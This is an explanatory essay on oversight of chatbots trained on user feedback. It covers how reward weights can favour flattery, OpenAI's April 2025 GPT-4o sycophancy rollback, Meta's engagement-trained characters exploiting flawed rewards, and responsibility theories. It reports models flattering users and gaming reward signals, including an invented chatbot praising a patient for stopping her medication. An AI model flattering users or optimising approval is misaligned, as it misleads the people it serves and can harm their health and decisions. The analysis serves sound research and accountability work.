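Some invented numbers show why the weights matter so much. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A candid reply explains why the plan will probably lose money. A flattering reply praises the plan and mentions the risk in passing. Three reward models score both replies:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | User approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
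| Flattering reply | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |

The company gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, as Meta did in its experiment with hearts, and adds user approval with a weight of w. The rewards are then

candid: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2w = 0.83 + 0.2w

flattering: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7w = 0.745 + 0.7w

When approval has no weight, the candid reply scores 0.085 higher than the flattering one. The flattering reply gains 0.5 on it for every unit of w, so it wins once w passes 0.085 / 0.5 = 0.17. The candid reply wins 0.85 to 0.815 at a weight of 0.1 and loses 0.89 to 0.955 at a weight of 0.3. The users' clicks and the reward model trained on them are the same in both cases, but at the higher weight training pushes the chatbot towards praising bad plans because somebody at the company changed one number.

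Users' reactions also affect which reply wins. If the flattering reply had scored only 0.3 for approval, the weight would have to exceed 0.85 for that reply to win. This threshold is the candid reply's lead on everything else divided by the flattering reply's lead in approval, and users determine only the lead in approval. Still, the company can calculate both the weight and the threshold and can change the weight, while users can't see either.

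The threshold also differs from one pair of replies to the next. If the candid reply were better by only 0.02 and the gap in approval stayed at 0.5, flattery would win at any weight above 0.04. At a low weight, flattery therefore wins mostly where the candid reply is barely better, while at a high weight it wins even where the difference is large. If a team doubles all the approval scores, the threshold is cut in half even though the weight stays the same.

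### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to make such decisions for GPT-4o, which the company updated repeatedly to change the model's personality and make it more helpful. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one model.

The April update included changes to how the model used feedback from users and memory of earlier conversations, and to how recent its data were. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the weights, but the invented example shows how this can happen. Approval has a weight of 0.1, and the flattering reply scores 0.5 higher on it. Suppose another team adds a second signal with the same weight and the same gap in scores. Either signal alone leaves the candid reply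 ahead by 0.035. Together they give the flattering reply a gain of 0.1, which is more than the 0.085 it needs to overtake the candid one.

OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. It generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Employees with long experience of designing model behaviour also talk to each candidate before release, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this model felt slightly off.

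OpenAI had to choose between the metrics and its testers, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call" and wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This acceptance of responsibility clearly supports the view that the company is the overseer.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on accounts from more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. The most successful was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day. By then, return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. Nick Turley, now the head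 of ChatGPT, remembers that decision as controversial because some colleagues wondered why it mattered whether people used the product. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true, since a discussion among colleagues is not a formal test result. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than "slightly off" when it decided to go ahead.

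Once everyone had the update, many users complained. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Users had responded favourably to the update in the A/B test and unfavourably after its release, and both times OpenAI decided what to do.

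The flattery broke OpenAI's own rules. Fortune pointed out that the Model Spec already required the model to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Training had moved the model away from the Spec, but OpenAI had set the reward too, so the company set the standard whether that standard was the Spec or the reward.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company could say that it had misjudged the evidence about HH, but it knew about GG's fault and accepted it to keep those gains.

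OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most of these changes move authority from users' combined reactions to employees' judgement. A plan to let interested users try some models early gives a little authority back to users, because they can explain what they dislike.

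The company explained itself quickly, but it chose how much to explain, and outsiders can't tell from its account how much weight users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had. The case for calling it the overseer is therefore weaker on accountability than on its power to stop the model, though families of users have since sued it over GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI did with user signals afterwards

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on feedback from users long before it used the thumbs signal. A Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained a reward model on their choices.

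Early versions of GPT-4o that had learned heavily from user reactions were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. A person who worked on the model called the effect on daily use a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some employees had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

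Three months after the rollback, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was trying to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether someone liked an answer at the time. It cared less about time spent in the app than about whether people had done what they came for. It still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits may well reflect usefulness, but they had also counted in favour of HH.

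GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month, flattered people less. *Egy korszak véget ér*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that in OpenAI's own targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. In the company's early measurements from real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying subscribers. Many users found the new model cold and protested, so Altman brought GPT-4o back for subscribers. User complaints had also led OpenAI to change course in April, but this time many of the users wanted the more sycophantic model.

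Pressure to please users then increased. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer model was not connecting with people, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, with Google catching up, Altman declared a "code red", asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and said OpenAI should be at the top of the LM Arena rankings. OpenAI made this decision knowing what had happened in April. According to Low, OpenAI said that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said that it balanced this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

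The Model Spec of October 2026 is firmer about approval. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails in the cases its users did not fully anticipate, which is where they most need its abilities. It also warns there against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The standard is sensible, but in April 2025 the Spec already told the model not to flatter people. Whether OpenAI keeps to the standard depends on the rewards it uses in training and on its tests.

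### Engagement as the goal at Meta

OpenAI treated engagement as one measure among several, but *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper from Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), states it as the goal. The paper describes models that play the AI characters people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The Meta team built 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

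Week-long A/B tests measured engagement in two ways. *Breadth* is the share of the week's measuring periods in which people were active, averaged over everyone in the group. *Depth* is the average amount of use among those who used the product at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised both, by up to 8.8 percent for breadth and 19.4 percent for depth. Depth can mislead on its own. If three people send 60, 30 and 3 messages, the average is 31, but if the third person stops using the product, it rises to 45. Breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to track both.

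Engagement is a statistic about many people over a week, so nobody can calculate how a small change to the numbers inside a model would affect it. Training needs a reward that can be computed for each reply. Meta's main reward model learned from hired annotators who compared two replies and picked the more engaging one. They also marked replies that refused a harmless request or repeated a stock phrase, and the team revised the questions it asked them as new faults appeared in public use. The annotators judged the replies, but Meta had told them what to look for, and it mainly wanted replies that kept people chatting.

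Meta also decided whose conversations to learn from. The team removed conversations that failed its privacy and safety filters and thinned out prompts that were very similar. At least 10 percent of the sample had to be opening exchanges, and no character could supply more than 3 percent of the conversations. If one character accounted for 20 percent of all chats, its share of the sample would fall to 3 percent. The cap is easy to defend because it stops the model from learning mostly about a few popular characters, but it also affects how much different users' conversations count, and users had no part in that decision.

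The focus on engagement made the models worse at other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5 percent on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6 percent on a programming test, while the Llama model it was built on scored 68.0 and 86.0 percent. This hardly matters to someone chatting with a fictional character. The models got much better at staying in character, with the share of replies that violated a character's instructions falling from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8.

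Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05 percent and lowered depth by 2.9 percent, after version 11 had raised them by 4.47 and 18.2 percent. On conversations from the public, the reward model had scored version 12's replies above the old version's 70.7 percent of the time, higher than the 50 to 65 percent usual for successful versions. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards kinds of replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now aim for a win rate of about 60 percent and treat anything above 65 percent as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, and engagement improved again.

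Emojis multiplied in versions 11 and 12. The team changed its annotator guidelines and data mix after version 12, when engagement also dropped. People had used version 11 much more than its predecessor, so engagement didn't reveal the problem then, just as the rising number of hearts hadn't revealed the goodbyes.

### Why Meta's team kept user signals out of the reward

Nie and colleagues tried five user signals. For each one they trained a model to predict, from the conversation and the latest reply, whether the user would carry on within ten minutes, send a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write a comment. In a small study, the predictions of carrying on and of a thumbs-up correlated closely with the annotators' reward model. That would seem to recommend them as rewards, but the team found four biases that reinforcement learning could exploit:

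- Users often ignore a clarifying question and save their thumbs-up for the concrete answer that follows. A model of their clicks therefore prefers long answers to useful questions.
- They tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. This rewards flattery and farewells, as hearts did in Meta's other chatbot.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. The model can predict a reaction by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
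- Satisfaction with earlier turns affects the prediction too much, so a poor reply can get credit for a good one that came before it.

Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, the team kept the user signals out of direct reinforcement learning and gave them a smaller role in choosing training examples. A model writes several replies to a prompt, and the system ranks them, partly by predicting whether the user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The best reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This is safer because the system can only choose among a few existing replies, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving the model towards whatever a flawed signal rewards. The failure of version 12 is weaker evidence against user signals than the four biases are, since a reward model built on annotators' choices can also become unreliable when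 a model is trained too heavily to maximize its score.

Meta's Love-reaction team made the opposite choice and put hearts directly into the reward. Both teams worked for the same company and received reactions from large numbers of users, but the researchers decided whether those reactions became a reward. Someone who thinks that users are the overseers could answer that users still had final say over the characters, because Nie and colleagues judged each version by how much people used it. But Meta had chosen use as the measure of success, so a person who stayed up late talking to a character would have counted as a success even if they wanted to spend less time with it.

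### Whether a company can intend what it did not foresee

A critic can accept all this and still doubt that the model reflects the company's intentions. Nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to encourage the idea of a soggy cereal café. A company that trains on thumbs-ups intends to produce answers people like, but it may not intend flattery, even if people like being flattered. Similarly, a school that hires a popular teacher does not intend easy marks, even if the teacher turns out to be popular because of them.

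The doubt is more serious where the company can't read the signal. The four biases at Meta were not visible in any single click. Even an unwanted effect that the team has identified can be hard to remove. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not raise the score. Over 120 steps of training, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model imitated the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

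People who hold the company responsible reply that when OpenAI adds thumbs ratings to the reward, it decides that the model should do more of whatever earns a thumbs-up, as far as the other weights allow. It could use a lower weight, wait until it has better tests or, as Nie and colleagues did, leave the signal out of reinforcement learning. On this view, the company acts intentionally when it chooses the signal, even if it does not know everything the model will learn to do as a result.

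OpenAI also knew a good deal about the general risk. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told them that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concern dated from 2020 and involved an AI companion app, so it does not show that anyone predicted the effects of this particular update, but it does make it hard to argue that sycophancy came as a complete surprise.

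The reply becomes stronger the longer a company keeps a signal. When the April update went out, OpenAI could say that it had not expected the thumbs to have this effect. It published an explanation of the effect on 2 May, so when Altman asked for better use of user signals in December, the company knew the risk. It may have been right to think that it could now avoid the harm, and it certainly didn't want another sycophantic model. But a company that keeps a signal after learning about its side effects has judged the benefit to be worth the risk, which is much closer to intending the result than adopting the signal in ignorance was.

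None of this covers effects that nobody has noticed. OpenAI admits that its tests won't catch everything and that it sometimes learns about problems only from real use. A company can't have decided to keep an effect it doesn't know about, and at most it has decided how hard to look for such effects. That may be enough to blame the company for a bad result, but it is a stretch to say that the model is then carrying out the company's intentions.

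## The view that no one is the overseer

If neither the company nor its users chose what training taught a model, some people conclude that the model has no overseer.

In an invented case, a company trains its chatbot partly on thumbs-ups. Over several months, users give a million of them to answers that are slightly too admiring, and the next version flatters people. Ruth, who takes tablets for high blood pressure, tells this version that she feels fine and is going to stop taking them. The chatbot congratulates her on listening to her body. She stops, and some weeks later she has a stroke.

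Between them, different people more or less did all of the overseer's tasks. Users judged the answers. A policy team wrote a standard that required honesty, and an engineer in effect wrote a second one by choosing how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would count. A release manager could have stopped the new version but saw only good test results. After the stroke, a spokesperson who had played no part in any of this explained it to the press.

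On this view, several people can share the role of overseer only if their tasks are connected. A driving examiner and the ministry that wrote the rules both know those rules, and the ministry can check the examiner's work. In Ruth's case, nobody connected the tasks. The users did not know that they were judging answers on behalf of strangers, and the policy team did not know what the model was learning from the thumbs. The manager could stop the release but had no sign that anything was wrong.

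### Many hands

In the classic account of this difficulty, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that many government officials contribute to a policy in different ways, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. This is the *problem of many hands*. The usual responses assign responsibility either to those at the top of the hierarchy or to the collective as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the result and whether they acted willingly.

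Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses these two tests to reject some familiar excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in a large organisation, where people are replaceable. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each possible replacement, and then no one is responsible. So the engineer who chose the weight can't escape responsibility by saying that a colleague would have chosen the same one. Ignorance is an excuse only if it did not result from negligence. An executive can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

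In Ruth's case, the tests would probably show that several people were partly responsible. But Thompson accepts that even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the harm may be much greater than all their faults combined. Ruth's stroke may have followed from three faults, none of them grave: a weight that was a little too high, a test that nobody had got round to writing, and a release that looked reasonable on the figures.

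A trained model may make the problem worse, because its many hands are "folded into a single artifact", as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) puts it. In a ministry, a memo has an author, and a colleague may catch a mistake in it before the policy takes effect. Training combines the approvals, the engineer's weight and the written principles in the same set of numbers, and usually no one checks the finished model's answers before users see them. The company can't trace Ruth's answer to a particular click, but it can train a second version without the thumbs, ask both versions about blood pressure tablets, and see whether the flattery disappears. If it does, the decision to use the thumbs contributed to the flattery, and particular people made that decision.

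### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that in societies that depend on computers, people would suffer harm and nobody would answer for it, sometimes out of puzzlement and sometimes to avoid blame. She identified four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revises them for machine learning.

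The first barrier is the problem of many hands. Different people choose the data, define the task, train the model and monitor it in use, and they often start from another company's components. User reactions add millions more contributors, including people whom the model later harms. Cooper and colleagues note that when users take part in design, others can shift the blame onto them. Ruth may once have given a thumbs-up to a flattering answer, and the company could say that she and people like her had asked for this.

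The second barrier is the habit of treating errors as "bugs" that come with any large program and are nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. If a model detects tumours with 94 percent accuracy, its developers can describe each mistake as one of the expected 6 percent. The excuse is weaker for flattery, because Ruth's chatbot did not malfunction. The company set the training system to raise approval, and it did. As tools improve, an error that once seemed unavoidable can also come to look like negligence.

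Nissenbaum's third barrier is blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. "The model learned to flatter" is true, but it leaves out the people who set the reward. When user reactions are the training signal, a company can also blame the users, since an A/B test may show that they preferred the flattering version. Cooper and colleagues describe makers of automated vehicles who shift blame onto the human in the car. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent, but she alone bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. A chatbot's user could be blamed in the same way, since the user is usually the person nearest to the harm.

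The fourth barrier is ownership without liability, in which technology companies claim strong rights over their products and data while disclaiming responsibility for harm. The terms of service that let a company train on Ruth's conversations may also disclaim any guarantee of the answers she gets. Whether that disclaimer holds up is a legal question, but Cooper and colleagues distinguish liability from accountability. A company could compensate Ruth without explaining how its chatbot came to flatter her.

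These barriers make it easy for everyone involved to blame someone or something else. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on lonely people who turn to chatbots for advice, calls this "mutual deflection". But people can be responsible even when they are hard to identify, and the barriers can weaken. Many researchers treated discrimination by algorithms as a fault to correct rather than dismissing it as an unavoidable result of statistics, and Cooper and colleagues think this raised expectations of everyone who builds such systems.

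### The responsibility gap

Matthias makes a more radical claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004), that with machines that learn, there may be nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible, however well we investigate. A person is responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have control, meaning they can choose freely among suitable alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

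Matthias then imagines a lift in an office tower that learns from people's movements in the building. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it learns to wait there. One day it leaves an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this particular wait, because the lift had changed its own program since it left the factory. Learning by trial and error also requires errors. As the programmer's influence shrinks, the influence of the machine's surroundings grows, and those surroundings may include many users. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for everything it does.

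This fits deployment feedback well. But the lift changes while it is running, whereas a chatbot company usually decides whether to release each new version. That decision gives its staff a kind of control that the lift's manufacturer lacked. Their control weakens as the cycle gets shorter, and a cycle of about five hours, like Cursor's, leaves little time to examine each version closely.

None of the million people who gave a thumbs-up meets either condition. Each controlled their own click but not the chatbot's behaviour, which would have been the same without that click, and none knew what the chatbot would learn from it.

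The engineer had control, because a lower weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have trained the chatbot less strongly to win approval. It is less clear that the engineer knew enough about the effects. They might have known that these ratings reward flattery a little, but not that a colleague was adding a second change with the same effect, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's April update.

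An executive could have delayed the release, so the executive also had control. Whether the executive had enough knowledge depends on how specifically we describe the outcome. Nobody could have known that the chatbot would congratulate Ruth, but after April 2025 any executive in the industry could have known that a model trained on approval might flatter people about decisions that matter to their health. If this more general knowledge is enough, as Thompson's view of negligence implies, there is no responsibility gap at the top of the company.

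Matthias would object that statistics don't settle responsibility, because knowing how often lifts work well doesn't rule out a particular error. But a company with millions of users regularly makes decisions about rates. Suppose its chatbot gives ten million medical answers a month, and one in 10,000 encourages someone to drop a treatment they need. The company should then expect about 1,000 such answers every month, and not knowing Ruth's name doesn't seem to excuse it. Matthias also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. That leaves a responsibility gap for individual errors, but a much smaller one for the decision to put the machine into use.

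### The company as a single agent

*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to older problems. Llorca Albareda's 2024 summary of the argument considers three views of AI. If AI is not a moral agent, or is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. If AI is a responsible agent, the argument leads instead to collective agency, the idea that a group can itself act and be responsible.

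Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are not responsible agents. A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and picks one partly at random, which Keshet does not count as choice. On Keshet's account, the model is also neither committed to its outputs nor guided by reasons. Functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, may disagree. They would still have to explain how a chatbot could answer to Ruth and bear consequences for what it told her.

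If the responsibility gap is really a problem of many hands, we know to look among the people involved, but we don't yet know which of them is responsible. Llorca Albareda suggests that AI does give people new things to be responsible for, such as huge collections of data and training criteria. In Ruth's case, these include the decision to collect thumbs ratings and the weight the engineer gave them.

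Another answer, based on the idea of collective agency, is that the company itself is the responsible agent. A group's decision may differ from what most of its members want. In a hypothetical case, three managers must decide whether to release a model. Under the company's rule, they vote separately on whether it is accurate enough and whether it is honest enough, and release it if both votes pass.

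| | Accurate enough? | Honest enough? | Personally favours release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both votes pass by two to one, so the company releases the model, although two of the three managers oppose it. The company has reasons for its decision, but only one manager accepts both of them, and that manager could not have carried either vote alone. The philosopher Philip Pettit has described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible for an outcome though none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think this conclusion is premature, mainly because of the method used to reach it.

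*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports their later proof that a procedure like this one can avoid both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility only if a single person determines the decision. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. A company that shares the power to release a model in this way must therefore accept either a gap or fragmentation. Fragmentation may be the lesser evil, since the second manager can at least explain the vote on accuracy and the third manager the vote on honesty.

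Porter and colleagues accept that institutions are moral agents, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members. Thompson doubts that much depends on whether institutions are moral agents, since society can fine an organisation either way, and individuals will still bear the cost and have to make the changes. Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible.

Corporate agency nevertheless directly challenges the view that no one is the overseer. A company's procedures might connect judging answers to correcting the model even if no individual understands the whole process, but the procedures have to make that connection. At Ruth's company, no test measured flattery, and the release manager had no information about what the model was learning from the thumbs ratings. The company may well be responsible for failing to oversee the model, but that doesn't mean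 it oversaw the model.

### Cause, intention and answerability

People who say that nobody was responsible for Ruth's stroke may mean that nobody caused the chatbot's behaviour, that nobody intended it, or that nobody has to answer for it. These claims need to be considered separately.

Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause of an event if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the event. Suppose that any 600,000 of the million thumbs-ups, but no fewer, were enough to make the chatbot flatter Ruth, given the engineer's weight and the decision to release. No single click was necessary, since 999,999 would remain without it, and none was sufficient alone. But each click is a necessary element of a sufficient set made up of that click, 599,999 others, the engineer's weight and the decision to release. By this test, each of the million clicks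 was a cause, possibly including one of Ruth's own.

So a million people, the engineer and the release manager all helped cause the flattery. As Porter and colleagues stress, being a cause isn't enough for moral responsibility. The contributions also differed greatly, since removing one click would have changed nothing, but a low enough weight would have prevented the flattery.

The no-overseer view is most convincing when it comes to intention. The users wanted to show that they liked an answer. The engineer wanted a more satisfying chatbot, and the release manager wanted happier customers. If Keshet is right, the chatbot had no intentions of its own. The company, if it is an agent, intended to please people. None of them intended Ruth to stop taking her tablets. But people often have to answer for harm they did not intend, as a driver does after glancing at a phone and hitting a cyclist.

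Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that people can be answerable for harm even when they were not careless. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to walk away as if the accident had nothing to do with him. The child's parents may ask him to account for it, even if he can only say that he did his best and the rest was beyond his control. Kiener concludes that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it or contributed to it, however slightly, and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Since engineers, testers, managers, regulators and users can all meet these conditions, Kiener thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap.

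Kiener includes the users of self-driving cars, who have a duty to stay alert and be ready to take over. In Ruth's case, people who click a thumbs-up have no comparable duty to protect strangers from the next version of a chatbot, especially if they don't know that their clicks will affect it, so they are not answerable for the flattery they helped cause. The engineer and the release manager also helped cause it, but their jobs included guarding against bad answers, so the number of answerable people may be a few dozen rather than a million.

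Kiener accepts that when many people are responsible, it may be impractical to hold them all answerable, while picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for someone in a suitable position to take responsibility openly, so that others can direct their demands at that person without injustice, but this depends on someone being willing. OpenAI did something like this when it accepted responsibility for misreading users' feedback about GPT-4o.

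Critics may reply that answerability without blame is not real responsibility, so the gap remains. Kiener answers that a gap exists only if what is missing is also needed. If people can get proper explanations from those who contributed to a harm, it is unclear why they would also need someone to blame, although blame may still be appropriate if the explanations reveal a fault. This answer is fairly persuasive about blame but less so about consequences, since Ruth might reasonably want the company to change the reward as well as explain it.

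People can also have a duty to answer without being made to answer. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability requires a forum that can demand an explanation, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. It may be hard to say who belongs in that forum. Ruth had a stroke, but the company exposed every user to the same flattery, and most of them probably enjoyed it and have no complaint. If there is no forum, a few dozen people can owe Ruth an answer and never have to give it. To that extent, the no-overseer view can hold even though many people are responsible.

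Thompson proposes appointing specific people as "overseers" of an organisation's structure, with a duty to look for defects and correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, we know whom to blame even when many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson points out that this adds more hands, but with more precise responsibilities. The overseers need to be independent, but they also need detailed knowledge, which comes largely from experience and friendships inside the organisation. Someone checking how thumbs-ups were changing Ruth's chatbot would have had to rely on the engineers who were using them to train it.

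## The view that an overseer has to be set up by public procedure

Thompson's overseers would look for defects in how a company works, but would not necessarily decide what its model should be good at. Some researchers think the public should have a say in that decision. On this view, a model that learns from millions of people has a proper overseer only once somebody sets up a procedure with open rules about who takes part and how to combine their opinions.

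Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should deliberately choose the rule for combining people's feedback. They draw on social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn many people's preferences or judgments into one decision. They point out that RLHF already merges raters' conflicting opinions when it fits a single reward model, usually by a rule that nobody chose and few people could describe. They expect a deliberately chosen rule to produce systems that are fairer, more widely accepted and less prone to factual mistakes, since a varied group is less likely to overlook something important.

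Proponents of this view would start from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect, including people who don't use it. If a landlord asks a chatbot to draft an eviction notice, the notice affects the tenant, who never sees the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Since a developer can't ask everyone, it could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Small children and animals would need somebody to speak for them.

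The developer must also decide what to ask people. Good feedback is natural to give, reveals what people value, and comes in a form that training can use. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy for people and usable in training, but it would reveal nothing about their values. Open comments can reveal people's values, but in 2024 Conitzer and colleagues thought that training methods could not yet use them. Methods that learn from users' follow-up messages have since removed much of that obstacle.

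### How a group's judgments could become a reward

Conitzer and colleagues start from a basic form of RLHF in which one person ranks the answers to each prompt. In their alternative, *reinforcement learning from collective human feedback*, several people, whom they call a jury, rank the same answers. A voting rule combines the jury's rankings into one, and the reward model learns from the result. The rest of the training stays the same. OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons for InstructGPT, so a jury would multiply the cost.

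Another version needs fewer raters per prompt. The developer records relevant features of each rater and trains a model to predict how a person with those features would rate an answer. The developer then generates a large set of profiles that matches the stakeholder population and uses the model to predict a rating for each one. A stated rule combines these predictions into the reward.

Suppose programmers rate a terse answer 9 out of 10, retired people rate it 3, and programmers supply 90 percent of the ratings. The plain average is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4. If the population has as many retired people as programmers, the average over representative profiles is 6. Deployment feedback needs this kind of correction because some users react far more often than others. But if retired people rarely react, the model has little data for learning their ratings, so the corrected figure is partly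 a guess.

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest simulating a vote. A voting rule uses the predicted ratings to choose a winner among several answers, and the language model learns to imitate the winner, so this version needs no reward. A developer could even hold the vote each time somebody asks a question, generating many candidate answers and returning the winner. The rule could also choose three winners, which the chatbot would present as typical answers.

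Sometimes it may be better not to combine views. Diners who can't agree on a restaurant can split up, and people with very different values could likewise have different models. But this may divide people unnecessarily, and a national government may need one system for all its citizens.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic already had a training method in which a language model does part of the raters' work by applying written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, the model reads two answers to a prompt together with a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices are used to train the reward model. Together, the principles form the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this method has an advantage over RLHF because the public can read and debate a constitution, whereas crowdworkers' choices are opaque.

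In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write a constitution for an AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, representative by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and proposals that a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275 statements. One of the rejected statements was that the AI should report illegal activity.

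Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two. Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

GAC = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose that group 1 has 700 members and group 2 has 300. If everyone in group 1 and 60 percent of group 2 agree with a statement, it has 88 percent support overall and a score of 0.60. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports has 86 percent support overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

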